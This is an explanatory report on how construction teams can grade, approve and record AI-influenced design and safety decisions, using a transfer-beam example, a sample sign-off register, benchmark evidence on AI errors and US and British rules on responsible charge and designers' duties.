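# Human approval and audit trails for AI-assisted design and safety decisions in construction

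## How construction decisions are approved, and where AI enters them

Human approval of AI-assisted work in construction means that a named, competent person accepts, changes or rejects an AI system's output before anyone builds from it. An audit trail is a time-ordered, tamper-evident set of records that lets someone else later trace how a result was reached. Engineers have long put their names on drawings and kept their calculations so that others could check them. Since about 2023, AI software has begun to draft part of what they sign for: calculations, answers about building codes, member sizes, comments on suppliers' drawings, and hazard warnings from site cameras. A project decision counts as AI-influenced when an AI output could have changed the decision itself or the options to choose from.

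People and firms remain responsible for the building. According to Samsami in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, the rules that bind civil engineers in the United States do not address AI software, and constrain its use only by requiring a qualified person to do certain work personally.

### One beam, from brief to built work

One example is a transfer beam in an apartment block, a deep concrete beam that carries the load of a column above it sideways to two supports so that the ground floor can stay open. The client creates the need for the beam by asking for a shop without columns. The architect decides where the columns above come down. The structural designer then calculates the loads and chooses the beam's depth and reinforcing steel.

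Suppose the beam spans 8 metres between simple supports and the column applies a force of 900 kilonewtons (kN) at the middle. Almost everything that follows depends on that force. Ignoring the beam's own weight, the largest bending moment is the force times the span divided by four, or 1,800 kilonewton-metres. The designer provides enough concrete and steel to resist that moment with a margin.

A checker reviews the loads, the computer model and the reinforcement. This is usually a second engineer in the same office, though for riskier structures it is sometimes another firm. In the United States, the engineer of record, the licensed engineer responsible for the structural design, then seals the drawings with their name and licence number and adds a signature and date. In doing so, the engineer attests that they prepared the work or had responsible charge of it, meaning that they directed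 and controlled it. Britain has no general state licence for structural engineers, so approval there depends more on firms' checking procedures, their contracts and designers' legal duties.

The building authority reviews the design next. In the United States, a city or county building department checks the drawings against the code and issues a permit. In England, a building control body does the equivalent job, and for residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall, the Building Safety Regulator must approve the design before construction starts. German states commonly require a state-recognised checking engineer to examine the calculations for larger structures.

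A permit set does not show every steel bar, so the contractor hires a steel fabricator to draw each one. The contractor then sends these shop drawings to the engineer of record as a *submittal*, which is a package of drawings, product data or samples showing how the contractor proposes to meet the design. The engineer approves it, approves it with comments, or rejects it. American contracts usually limit this review to conformity with the design concept and leave dimensions and quantities to the contractor, which makes the review easy to treat as a formality. In 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell and killed 114 people. A change to the hanger rods had doubled the load on a connection, and the engineer's office had stamped the shop drawings without recalculating the connection.

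A freshly poured concrete beam cannot support its own weight, so a temporary works designer decides what props and formwork will hold it until it hardens. British sites commonly also have a temporary works coordinator, who gives permission to load the props and later to remove them.

After the reinforcing steel is in place and before the concrete is ordered, a site supervisor or inspector compares the bars with the drawings. In construction, this check is called a *hold point*, meaning that work may not proceed until someone records its release. A hold point is one kind of approval point, a defined step at which a named, competent person must accept, change or reject something before it is used. Hold points tend to come just before work that will cover what needs to be inspected, as concrete covers the reinforcement in a beam.

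Hardly anyone in this chain reworks anyone else's decision. The inspector compares the steel with a drawing and has no reason to recompute the column load, and the fabricator takes the bar sizes as given. If the load figure of 900 is wrong and the checker misses it, the beam will be too weak even if every later approval is done competently.

### Four kinds of AI along the chain

A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that generates an answer from a prompt. Samsami describes it as a statistical function that returns the continuation it estimates to be most probable. A designer might ask an LLM which code clause sets the minimum shear reinforcement for a transfer beam. On its own, the model has no database in which to look up the answer. Many products reduce the risk of a made-up answer through retrieval, in which software finds passages of the actual code and supplies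 them to the model with the question. Prevatt (2026) writes in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* that discussions of automation in structural engineering tend to focus on load calculations, connection checks and code compliance because engineers have already made these tasks highly structured.

An *agent* is a system built around such a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools. It might open the fabricator's submittal, compare the bar schedule with the sealed drawings and draft the engineer's comments. The Construction Index, a British trade magazine, reported in 2026 that the engineering consultancy Arcadis will use agents from the company Nomic for such work, including drawing reviews, code checks and first-pass submittal review. For Samsami, the main question about an agent is what it may read and write. Once an agent can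 write into a project's document system or asset register, it is no longer just advisory, and its write permissions determine how far an error can spread.

*Generative design*, or optimisation, produces many candidate schemes and ranks them against stated goals. For this building, it could vary the column positions and beam depths across several hundred layouts and shortlist those that use the least concrete. Surveyors call this design optioneering. The designer still makes the choice, but only from the layouts the software has shortlisted.

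*Computer vision* interprets images. A system can use it on site camera footage to flag a worker within an excavator's swing radius or a scaffold edge without a guardrail. Recent systems often use vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words.

### How many firms use them

The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) and the software company Sage surveyed 951 US construction firms between 4 November and 15 December 2025. According to AGC's *Dampened Expectations* (2026), 61 percent use AI or plan to increase investment in it, up from 44 percent a year earlier. The 61 percent includes firms with investment plans as well as current users, so it is not a usage rate. Forty-five percent of firms use AI for office and administrative work, 23 percent for estimating and 20 percent for design or preconstruction.

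Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) analysed 1,883 construction responses to a worldwide Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) survey from the first quarter of 2026, giving each region equal weight. They found that 39 percent of organisations were in early pilots, 19 percent used AI regularly in specific processes (up from 12 percent a year before) and only about 4 percent reported widespread or full use. In the 2025 survey, which had more than 2,200 respondents, 45 percent reported no AI use, according to Construction Dive. In both years, respondents put safety and well-being near the bottom of the areas where they expected AI to matter over the next five years.

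Surveys of organisations can miss what individuals do. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask American workers directly. In the second quarter of 2026, 43.5 percent of those in construction said they use generative AI for their job, up from 37.4 percent a year earlier but down from 51.4 percent in the previous quarter. Sampling noise probably explains part of that swing. The figures cover all construction workers, from estimators to site labourers, so they do not give a separate rate for engineers.

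How firms use AI matters more here than how many use it. In July 2025 the Get It Right Initiative, a British non-profit that works on construction errors, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Error Reduction* that most firms were trying generative AI on low-risk jobs such as meeting notes. A fifth of AGC's respondents now apply AI to design or preconstruction, which is much closer to decisions such as the column load.

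### How the output fails

These systems are no longer weak at every task. The engineering firm Walter P Moore tested a model on the American professional engineering exam, and it scored about 70 percent, roughly what Dan Reynolds, the firm's AI leader, would expect of a graduate engineer. Reynolds told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) in March 2026 that even a score of 98 percent would not make him comfortable with autonomous design, because the remaining 2 percent of errors would be harder to find.

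The best-known AI failure is citing a clause that does not exist. Samsami recounts a 2024 study in which general-purpose models gave false answers to 58 to 88 percent of questions about US court cases, and a 2025 study in which commercial legal tools with retrieval did so on 17 to 33 percent of queries. Those figures are now out of date. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 newer models on citing Thai law from memory and checked each citation against the statute book. It found 19,815 citations of provisions that do not exist, but most came from two models in the Nemotron 3 Nano family, and the best models almost never invented any.

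A citation can also be wrong when the clause it cites exists. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi and EU data-protection law, has separate categories for article numbers outside the law's range, existing articles that do not answer the question, and repealed articles cited as if they still applied. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a fabrication rate of 24 percent, although the prompt always allowed it to answer that it was unsure. These rates can't be assumed to hold for building codes, but the categories fit well. If an AI tool cites clause 9.14 and no such clause exists, a checker can catch the error by looking it up. If the clause exists but governs something else, such as slabs, or comes from a superseded edition, the checker has to read it and know what it is for.

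Omitted loads are more dangerous because the arithmetic can be correct and nothing on the page looks odd. Suppose the column above the transfer beam also supports rooftop plant weighing 150 kN, and the AI's draft calculation leaves the plant out. The true force is 1,050 kN and the true moment is 2,100 kNm, so the draft understates the moment by a seventh.

The closest published evidence concerns whole structural models. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose language models on written descriptions of 20 plane frames, with ten runs per frame for each model. A result counted as correct only if the internal forces matched a reference solution. For the open-source program OpenSees, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 18 percent of runs and Gemini-3-Pro in 79 percent. Both models scored zero for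 the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS, mostly because their files broke strict format rules and would not load.

An engineer might reasonably find the zeros less worrying than they seem, because a file that will not load cannot mislead anyone.

GPT-5.2's OpenSees results are more troubling. Its scripts ran in 51 percent of attempts but were correct in only 18 percent, so about a third of all attempts produced a structural model that ran but had the wrong forces. One model had a beam across a bay with no storey at that height, and another was missing nodes. Every Gemini-3-Pro script that ran was correct. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

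Geng and colleagues also built their own system, which splits the job among several narrow agents, and it scored 98 to 100 percent on the same frames. They ran that test themselves, and although the frames had varied and irregular layouts, all of them consisted only of vertical columns and horizontal beams, described in a fixed template. The system's reasoning model was GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that had the 24 percent fabrication rate on data-protection law. This suggests that much of the reliability came from the narrow task and the structure around the model. General models had more trouble with three-dimensional frames. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026), two of them failed all ten problems. The errors included missing or inconsistent load definitions, which stopped the analysis from running. This evidence does not show how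 often a current model silently drops a load from an otherwise sound calculation.

An error by one AI agent can pass through several others before anyone notices it. An agent that reads the drawings might wrongly record the column load as 900 kN, a second might size the beam from that record, and a third might review the submittal against the resulting drawing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs, none of them in construction, and found a median of five recorded hops between the original error and its first visible symptom. Commonly, one agent reached a false conclusion and sent it to another, which acted on it. Misread observations tended to travel further than fabricated facts before they surfaced, which is a concern when agents read drawings. A later agent can also correct an earlier error, and *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*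 (2026) distinguishes such cases from those where a wrong message overrides a right answer. Samsami worries that each agent may have a competent owner while nobody is in a position to notice when later agents treat an earlier mistake as fact.

There is no good estimate yet of how often AI agents make errors in construction work. *AEC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving construction documents, lists among its limitations that it covers few documents, includes some artificial defects, and scores answers mostly by keywords or fixed output formats.

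Generative design software fails when a requirement is missing from its inputs. An optimiser that minimises concrete can propose a beam so shallow that the reinforcing bars cannot fit past each other at the supports, unless someone has entered bar spacing as a constraint. A designer would probably spot this error, but it is much harder to notice a safer layout that the software ranked 40th and never displayed.

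Vision systems can miss real hazards and raise false alarms. *SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 3,000 expert-verified photographs from Chinese building sites, and the best overall score was 60.7 out of 100. Missed hazards made up 71 percent of the cases in which a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, failed badly at describing a scene, and it often replied that the scene was safe. The stronger Kimi-K2.5 more often described plausible hazards that did not meet the experts' criteria, or raised alarms over safe scenes. Cui and colleagues deliberately selected difficult and unusual images, so models might score better on ordinary footage. The weak spots included scaffolding and guardrails, where missed hazards can lead to fatal falls.

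Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, investigated why false alarms happen. He edited 355 pairs of images so that the same worker stood either near an excavator or well clear of it. Two small open models classified 74 and 100 percent of the "clear" scenes as hazardous, even though their internal activations distinguished near from far quite well. Their answers depended mostly on whether a worker and an excavator appeared together. Larger models may do better, but a supervisor who gets an alarm every time someone walks across the site will soon start ignoring alarms. Models also cannot detect hazards the camera does not capture, such as a loose prop behind the formwork.

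The engineer of record for the transfer beam may be looking at a load that a chatbot drafted, on a layout that an optimiser shortlisted, with submittal comments that an agent wrote. The project team has to decide who must approve which of these, and at what point before the concrete is poured. It also has to decide which records to keep, so that someone who was not there can find out where the figure of 900 came from and who accepted it.

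## Which AI-influenced decisions need human sign-off

No project has enough engineering time for a named engineer to approve every decision that AI influences, and most of these decisions do not need such approval. To identify those that do, a team has to separate two questions that people easily confuse: whether AI influenced a decision, and whether someone could get hurt if the decision is wrong.

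### Two definitions

A decision is *AI-influenced* if an AI output could have changed its content or options. A decision is *safety-critical* if an unnoticed error in it could kill or injure people.

The words "capable of changing" matter because people are bad at judging what influenced them. An engineer who asks a chatbot for the minimum shear reinforcement, gets roughly the figure she expected and writes it down cannot say afterwards whether she would otherwise have looked harder. The words "nobody notices" mean that a team can't argue that a slab isn't safety-critical because a second engineer will check it. The slab is checked because an error in it could be dangerous, so the check can't be evidence that the slab isn't safety-critical.

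Some AI-influenced decisions are not safety-critical, and some safety-critical decisions do not involve AI. The British engineering practice Elliott Wood has used AI to search hundreds of planning applications near its project sites and flag those likely to involve substantial demolition, so that staff can look for materials to reuse. Elliott Wood's *From productivity to purpose* describes the task as an early experiment, and a wrong flag would at worst waste a few hours of someone's time. By contrast, a temporary works coordinator who reads the crushing strength of some concrete samples and gives permission to remove the props under a beam makes a safety-critical decision without AI. That decision also needs approval, for reasons that long predate AI.

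The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), separates the same two things in the draft framework for AI evidence it published in January 2025. C&M Health Law's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025) describes them as "model influence", how much the AI's evidence contributes relative to other evidence, and "decision consequence", how significant the harm would be if the decision were wrong. In an FDA example reported in BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement*, a model alone determines which patients go home for monitoring and which stay in hospital, so its influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a high-risk patient sent home could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment.

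The FDA treats AI influence as a matter of degree, whereas under the definition above a decision is either AI-influenced or not. The yes-or-no definition is cruder but probably suits construction better, because hardly anyone could say whether a chatbot supplied a tenth or half of a load estimate.

### The surveyors' test of material impact

Surveyors already work under a binding rule about AI influence. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out a professional standard that RICS members and RICS-regulated firms worldwide have had to follow since 9 March 2026, except where it conflicts with local legislation. RICS takes the standard into account in disciplinary cases, and Pullinger and Rowlands think judges probably will too. Structural engineers outside both groups have no duty under the standard, but its central test is useful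 to anyone.

The standard applies to AI outputs that have a "material impact" on the surveying service. To apply the test, a surveyor asks whether the output is capable of influencing the service and, if it is, what kind of influence it has in the circumstances. Pullinger and Rowlands explain that material outputs typically affect how the surveyor's work "is rendered meaningful", which is not much help by itself. Their examples are clearer:

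- a summary of documents that the surveyor then relies on in a report
- a text that makes up all or a significant part of an opinion
- a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault

These are only examples, as Ward (2026), in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*, points out, and the member or firm has to make the determination. RICS's *Responsible use of AI* offers room bookings as a use that is incidental to the service, but warns that a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that writes emails to clients may be material. If a surveyor and the regulator disagree, the RICS Regulatory Tribunal decides. In practice the scope will include the vast majority of firms that use AI-enabled software, according to Artefact's *The RICS sets global standards on the use of AI*. (Artefact, a data consultancy, employs a co-chair of the working group behind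 the standard.)

RICS deliberately left the phrase vague. Some of the 71 people and organisations that responded to its consultation asked for a tighter definition. The working group replied in RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) that a regulator needs vague phrasing for flexibility, and that a simple explanation would be enough because the question is often a matter of judgement.

A member or firm that expects a material impact must record that determination and the reasons for it. Members and firms that expect no material impact do not have to record that finding, because the working group agreed with respondents that doing so would create needless work, especially for small firms.

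If a building surveyor wrongly decides that an AI summary of structural defects was immaterial, the file will look the same as one from a job where nobody used AI. This is a safety weakness, and a construction team can fix it by writing one line against each safety-critical decision, such as "no AI used" or "AI used for formatting only". Other decisions would not need a line.

The test also measures influence and takes no account of physical danger. An AI-drafted valuation of a shop and an AI-drafted opinion on a cracked balcony can both meet it, and in either case the surveyor must then make a written decision about reliability. A project team needs another way to identify decisions that involve physical danger.

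### Classify the function or the product?

A team also has to settle what it is classifying. It could assess each piece of software that it buys, or each thing that the software does. Samsami argues for the second approach with a hypothetical contractor on a highway bridge repair programme, who buys a single AI platform that contains five agents:

| Agent | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
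| Specification compliance | Specifications, submittals, contracts | Non-conformance flags, draft answers to site queries |
| Inspection reporting | Photographs, past inspection records | Condition ratings in the asset register |
| Workforce allocation | Individual performance records | Crew assignments, subcontractor scores |
| Site safety monitoring | Camera streams | Missing-equipment and exclusion-zone events, inferences about operator fatigue |
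| Schedule and cost forecasting | Programme and progress data | Delay forecasts, advice on contingency |

Samsami finds a different legal position for each of the platform's five agents and concludes that a contractor who classifies the platform once will misclassify four fifths of it. That figure is a little high, because she places both workforce allocation and site monitoring in the EU's high-risk category. A contractor who called the whole platform high-risk would be wrong about three of the five agents, and the fatigue feature would remain a separate question. Her five positions also combine European AI law with American bridge inspection rules, which would seldom apply to the same bridge.

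Three out of five is still bad, and one of the mistakes is serious. An engineer would probably regard the condition ratings as the most safety-critical output on the platform, but they fall outside the EU's high-risk category. A contractor who managed only the outputs in that category would check the crew rota more closely than the bridge's condition ratings.

Her premise that write access determines what an error can reach is only partly right. Write access removes a chance to catch an error, but it doesn't make the error any worse. When an agent enters a condition rating in the asset register, everyone who uses the register sees it before anyone has checked it. A wrong figure from an agent that only gives advice can cause the same collapse if an engineer copies it onto a drawing.

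A contractor may also not know which functions in its software use AI. RICS observes that vendors often describe a system as "AI-powered" without saying where it uses AI. The large software platforms have also added AI features to existing subscriptions, according to Storey and colleagues, so a firm can acquire them without deciding to buy them. It is easier to start by listing the project's decisions and asking whether software could have changed each one.

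Even a clearly described function may be too broad to classify on its own, so the classification should apply to the function as used in a particular decision. The specification agent, for example, does the same job whether it is comparing paint colours or bolt grades. Car makers deal with a similar problem when they assess their design software under ISO 26262, a standard for functional safety in road vehicles. They ask whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how confident they are of preventing or catching it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains that the answers depend on the specific use of the tool within a project.

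The product still matters, because all five agents may change on the same day if the supplier replaces the underlying AI model. A list of functions alone would not show that the agents share a model. RICS-regulated firms must keep a register of each system and what they use it for, with the dates of first use and next review. Samsami would add an owner for each hand-off between agents. On her platform, the inspection agent's ratings feed the delay forecasts, and the specification agent's flags feed the subcontractor scores.

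### Four questions and four grades

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* advises firms to develop a checklist or risk matrix for problems such as structural safety, data security and delay. A matrix for sign-off can be quite small. For each AI-influenced decision, the team asks:

1. How bad could an error be?
2. How likely is an ordinary check to reveal it?
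3. Can someone reverse it before people are exposed to the danger?
4. May the AI write to project records, or does it only advise?

In the table below, the severity of the error determines the row, and the other answers determine the column. A single worrying answer moves the decision to the right.

| Worst credible result | Other answers all reassuring | At least one worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
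| Minor rework | No sign-off | Author's review |
| Serious cost or delay, nobody hurt | Author's review | Named approval |
| Death or injury | Named approval | Approval plus independent check |

In an *author's review*, the person who asked for the output compares it with its sources before using it. *Named approval* makes the decision an approval point. An *independent check* uses people, methods and tools that would not repeat the design's likely errors.

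An "ordinary check" is one the firm would do anyway, with its existing staff and in the time they actually get. If nobody knows whether that check would find the error, the team should treat the answer as worrying.

Teams should also be realistic about whether a decision can be reversed. A designer can correct an undersized slab before workers pour the concrete, but only if somebody notices the mistake, and people working on later steps mostly take the load figures as given. A team should therefore treat a decision as reversible only if it can name a later step at which someone would have a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

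Giving an AI write access is risky when other people can use its entries before anyone has accepted them, because the ordinary check then happens too late or not at all. The team can often lower the grade by changing a permission setting, which costs much less than an independent check.

The questions do not cover how often the AI is wrong. Samsami notes that suppliers in this sector publish no failure rates, so any number would be a guess, and a rate for one model version is weak evidence about the next. As a result, a very good tool gets the same grade as a poor one. A firm that has tested its tool on its own past projects could reasonably relax the requirements in the top two rows. It should be more careful with decisions that could kill someone, since the errors that testing misses are likely to be rare ones that checkers do not expect.

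ISO 26262 is more lenient on this point. Even if a tool could introduce an error, the standard requires only the lowest level of confidence in the tool when there is high confidence that the error would be caught. The matrix above requires at least named approval for any decision that could injure someone, because checks in construction usually consist of a person reading a document, and people sometimes miss errors.

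In line with the bottom row, the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* says that a competent chartered or licensed human engineer must check LLM-assisted work once it is issued for review, and accept responsibility for it. The Institution strongly discourages firms from letting an LLM do that job. For the classes of British highway structure that require an independent check, it adds that the checker should not use a tool based on the same underlying model as the designer's tool.

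RICS rejected a graded approach for its own standard. Respondents had suggested matching the controls to the risk of each tool and its intended use, but the working group replied in the *Basis for Conclusions* that this would be too subjective and would make effective regulation impossible.

This objection has some merit, because two engineers can honestly disagree about whether a check would find an error, and a firm in a hurry will tend to give whichever answer lets it skip a check. A regulator that must hold firms worldwide to one rule may well be better off with a flat minimum. But a project team has only a few experienced checkers and must decide what they look at this week. If it refuses to grade, it will still make that choice, but without recording why. RICS itself requires firms to rate their AI risks red, amber or green, or by a similar method, so its approach also involves subjective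 judgment. A team can limit the problem by recording a reason for each answer and having someone other than the tool's main user set the grade.

### A register for a 12-storey block

Take a hypothetical 12-storey concrete apartment block with a shop at street level, a bigger building than the one with the 8-metre beam. Some of the columns above the shop stand on a transfer slab, which does the same job as the transfer beam. The whole building rests on a piled raft, a thick concrete slab that shares the load between the soil and a set of piles. The register might begin like this:

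| Decision | What the AI does | Worst result | Ordinary check reveals error? | Reversible in time? | AI writes before anyone accepts? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which demolition sites to search for reusable materials | Flags planning applications | Minor rework | Yes | Yes | No | No sign-off |
| Concrete quantities for the budget | Measures volumes from the digital model | Serious cost | Yes | Yes | No | Author's review |
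| Delivery dates for façade panels | Updates the shared programme | Serious delay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named approval |
| Strength of the transfer slab | Finds code clauses and drafts the calculation | Death or injury | No | No | No | Approval plus independent check |
| Pile layout under the raft | Writes code that passes loads between two analysis programs | Death or injury | No | No | No | Approval plus independent check |
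| Acceptance of reinforcement shop drawings | Compares them with the sealed drawings and drafts comments | Death or injury | Yes | Yes | No | Named approval |
| When to remove the props under the transfer slab | Predicts concrete strength from sensor readings | Death or injury | Yes | No | No | Approval plus independent check |
| Exclusion zones for next week's crane lifts | Drafts the zones from the lifting plan | Death or injury | Yes | Yes | No | Named approval |
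| Fewer safety walks, because cameras watch the slab edges | Raises alerts about missing guardrails | Death or injury | No | No | No | Approval plus independent check |

Another team could reasonably disagree with some of these answers. The grades also assume that the ordinary checks happen as planned. If the lifting supervisor stops comparing the zones with the plan before each lift, the grade in that row no longer applies.

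The transfer slab gets the top grade because of *punching shear*, a failure in which the slab breaks in a ring around a column and the column pushes through. Engineers had trouble with this well before chatbots existed. The Institution of Structural Engineers' resources on transfer slabs include a safety report on punching shear in flat slabs that support out-of-line columns. An ordinary check could also miss a load that an LLM's draft leaves out, such as the rooftop plant in the beam example.

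The piled raft example is based on real practice. The British firm Heyne Tillett Steel uses AI to generate code that lets its engineers analyse models across different software packages. Its structural and geotechnical teams jointly analyse how soil and structure interact to optimise piled rafts. The firm says its teams could not do this work manually and without prior coding knowledge. An ordinary reviewer therefore can't redo it by hand. She can still add up the building's total load and compare it with what the piles and soil can carry, which would expose a gross error but not a load the code had assigned to the wrong pile.

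The shop drawings row shows how a change in the agent's permissions can change the sign-off required. Currently, the agent drafts comments, an engineer compares them with the sealed drawings, and an inspector looks at the steel before the concrete arrives. Suppose the supplier then releases a feature that lets the agent mark a submittal "approved" by itself. The fabricator could cut steel based on that status, and the inspector would compare the bars with a drawing that no engineer has read. The row would therefore move up to approval plus independent check, even though the AI model and its task are the same as before.

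Four of the nine rows have the top grade, but three of them should add little expense because a careful project would already arrange a second check of the transfer slab, the piles and the removal of the props. The fourth is included only because somebody wanted to cut the safety walks, and the team can avoid that check by keeping the walks.

Each row in the register also needs an owner and a date. Samsami wants firms to record the classification before they deploy the function, because the legal obligations apply whether or not the firm has classified it. The Institution of Structural Engineers asks firms to have a way to shut down unsafe AI tools and find projects where the errors may have gone unnoticed. Both are much quicker if someone can search the register for every decision the tool influenced.

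### Where the grading gets difficult

#### A summary of the ground report

An engineer might ask an LLM for a two-page summary of a 200-page ground investigation report, and the summary might leave out a layer of soft peat found in one of the fourteen boreholes. The team might never enter the summary in the register because it doesn't look like a decision. It should take the grade of whatever relies on it, which here is the foundation design.

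Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, discuss a similar case, in which an AI summary of a lease misses the effect of an unusual break clause. They expect the surveyor to determine whether the summary is reliable and to identify any omissions. That is the right duty, but finding omissions requires checking the source, so the independent checker has to go back to the borehole logs. This takes back some of the time saved, though perhaps not most of it, since the logs are a fairly small part of such a report and the engineer can still use the summary to navigate the rest.

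#### An optimiser that discarded options nobody saw

Suppose the software generates 400 column layouts for the block and displays the ten that use the least concrete. All ten need the transfer slab. Layout 40, which is not displayed, runs every column straight down to the foundations. It would have made the shop slightly awkward, but workers would not have had to prop a heavy slab.

The choice among the ten is AI-influenced because the software set the options. RICS's example of an output that recommends where to look for a fault supports this, since such an output matters largely because of the places the surveyor then doesn't look. It is harder to say whether the choice is safety-critical. Later calculations should establish that the chosen layout can stand up, but no code check will show that a safer one existed. It seems right to count the choice as safety-critical, because a prop can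 fail and kill a worker even if the permanent design complies with the code.

Because nobody can sensibly approve 390 rejections one at a time, a named person can instead approve the goals and constraints before the run, including whether the software accounts for how hard each layout is to build. After the run, an independent checker can rank all 400 layouts by another measure, such as the number of columns that don't run straight down, and examine the layouts that rank best.

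#### A hazard the system did not flag

An approval procedure that starts only when an AI system produces an output will not start when the system misses a hazard. For example, a camera system monitoring the edges of the upper floors may fail to send an alert about a missing guardrail on the ninth floor.

The absence of an alert counts as AI influence if it changes what people do, such as when supervisors skip the ninth floor because the screen is clear. It doesn't count if they walk every floor each morning regardless. When supervisors do rely on the cameras, the decision to grade is the standing decision to do so, which somebody made weeks earlier and perhaps never wrote down. The last row of the register covers this decision. Since vision models have done badly on scaffolding and guardrails in tests, the independent check should be a person inspecting the ninth floor rather than a second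 look at the same footage. Sampling the alerts wouldn't help either, because a missed hazard doesn't produce one.

#### Many trivial edits

Suppose an agent with permission to tidy the drawings adds small holes in the transfer slab for pipes. Each hole is minor, and the team has graded "add pipe hole" as author's review. Every hole near a certain column removes 2 percent of the length of slab around it that resists punching, the holes don't overlap, and the slab needs 85 percent of that length to carry the load. After seven holes, 86 percent remains, which is enough. The eighth leaves 84 percent, which is too little, but an engineer who reviewed that hole alone would see an edit just like the previous seven.

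Grading each edit separately is a mistake, because people will build from the whole drawing. A team can instead compare the current drawing with the last version a named person approved, and grade the whole difference. It can also rule that any edit takes the grade of the part it touches, so that even a small hole in the transfer slab goes to an engineer, while a hole in a partition wall does not. That rule will send the engineer some trivial edits. She can reduce the number by marking a zone around each column where the agent may not place holes, and letting it work freely in the partitions.

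## What a signature on AI-assisted work attests

In the United States, an engineer's seal on a design, such as one for a transfer slab, attests that the engineer was in responsible charge of the work. Responsible charge is harder to judge when AI has done part of that work.

### Responsible charge

Each US state licenses its own engineers through boards that belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template that states can adopt, defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. It defines a seal only as "a symbol, image, or list of information". The seal matters because state rules forbid engineers to put it on work they did not control.

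Those five words about control leave much undefined. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body with no licensing powers, goes further in its position statement *Responsible Charge*. Under that statement, the engineer takes an active part from conception to completion and makes the engineering decisions personally or through people she supervises. An engineer who only reviews documents after others have prepared them, and had no part in developing the design, does not qualify. The wording is older than today's AI tools, as NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (2017), which was revised in 2019, already referred to engagement from conception to completion.

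Some states specify what they expect of the person in charge. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists acts that show an engineer is in charge, such as establishing the method of working, setting quality controls, talking to clients, reviewing designs and correcting errors. Under Minnesota Rules' *Responsible Charge and Direct Supervision*, the person in charge is the one who determines the design criteria and whose skill and judgment the plans embody.

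None of this requires the engineer of record to do the work personally. A graduate can do every calculation for the transfer beam, and the engineer of record who directed the graduate can properly seal the result. A final review is not enough, however good it is. The second engineer who checks the beam might spot the missing rooftop plant, but he didn't choose the design criteria or direct the work, so initialing the calculation does not make him the engineer of record.

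Legal liability is a separate matter. A firm can owe damages for a beam that none of its directors looked at, while an engineer who seals a drawing she never controlled has broken the licensing rules even if the building is sound. The NCEES definition of responsible charge leaves out liability, but the Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work.

The duty also extends beyond sealed documents. The Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024) points out that state laws typically require a seal on only certain documents, but require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of everything that counts as practising the profession, at any stage of a project. If an agent drafts the answer to a site query about moving a bar in the transfer beam, an engineer needs to be in responsible charge of that answer even though nobody will seal it.

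A seal is also worthless as evidence of an engineer's approval if someone else applied it. Many state boards report more cases of alleged sealing fraud, according to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026). Some involve online brokers who sell work with seals that are copied from real engineers or invented. For the council's August 2026 meeting, its licensure committee proposed clearer definitions of seals and signatures, but conceded that these would not solve the problem. The committee's chair, Lance Kinney, raised the possibility of replacing the seal with digital authentication of the kind banks use. That would be better evidence of who signed, but it would not show whether the signer had directed the work.

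### Architects, and designers in Britain

American architects call their version *responsible control*. The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) defines it as holding ultimate authority over the design and technical decisions, and having the knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate and integrate them. This definition is easier to apply to AI than "personal supervision" because it includes delegation.

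NCARB's *Rules of Conduct* allows an architect to seal documents that she or "persons" under her responsible control prepared. Since software isn't a person, the sensible reading is that an architect who drafts with AI has prepared the document herself, as she would have with ordinary drafting software. On that reading, she can't treat a mistake in the document as a junior colleague's.

In Britain, anyone who does design work has legal duties, whether or not they sign it. These duties come from two sets of regulations that share job titles. The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015, which cover health and safety, define a designer as anyone who, in the course of a business, prepares or modifies a design or instructs someone under their control to do so. Designers must eliminate foreseeable risks to the people who will build, maintain or use the structure, so far as is reasonably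 practicable, and reduce or control the risks that remain. If a project has more than one contractor, the client must appoint a principal designer to plan, manage, monitor and coordinate health and safety before construction.

England added similar roles to its Building Regulations in October 2023. A designer must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the work, if built to the design, would comply with those regulations. The principal designer manages and coordinates the design work for the same purpose. When the work is complete, she signs a statement that she has fulfilled her duties.

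An architect who signs that statement for the apartment block attests that she managed and coordinated the design team. Unlike an American engineer of record, she doesn't claim to have directed the transfer beam calculation. The structural designer has his own duty for the beam, with or without a signature. Neither set of regulations mentions AI, but a designer who issues an AI-drafted calculation has still prepared a design. He would struggle to show that he took all reasonable steps if nobody had compared the loads in the calculation with the drawings.

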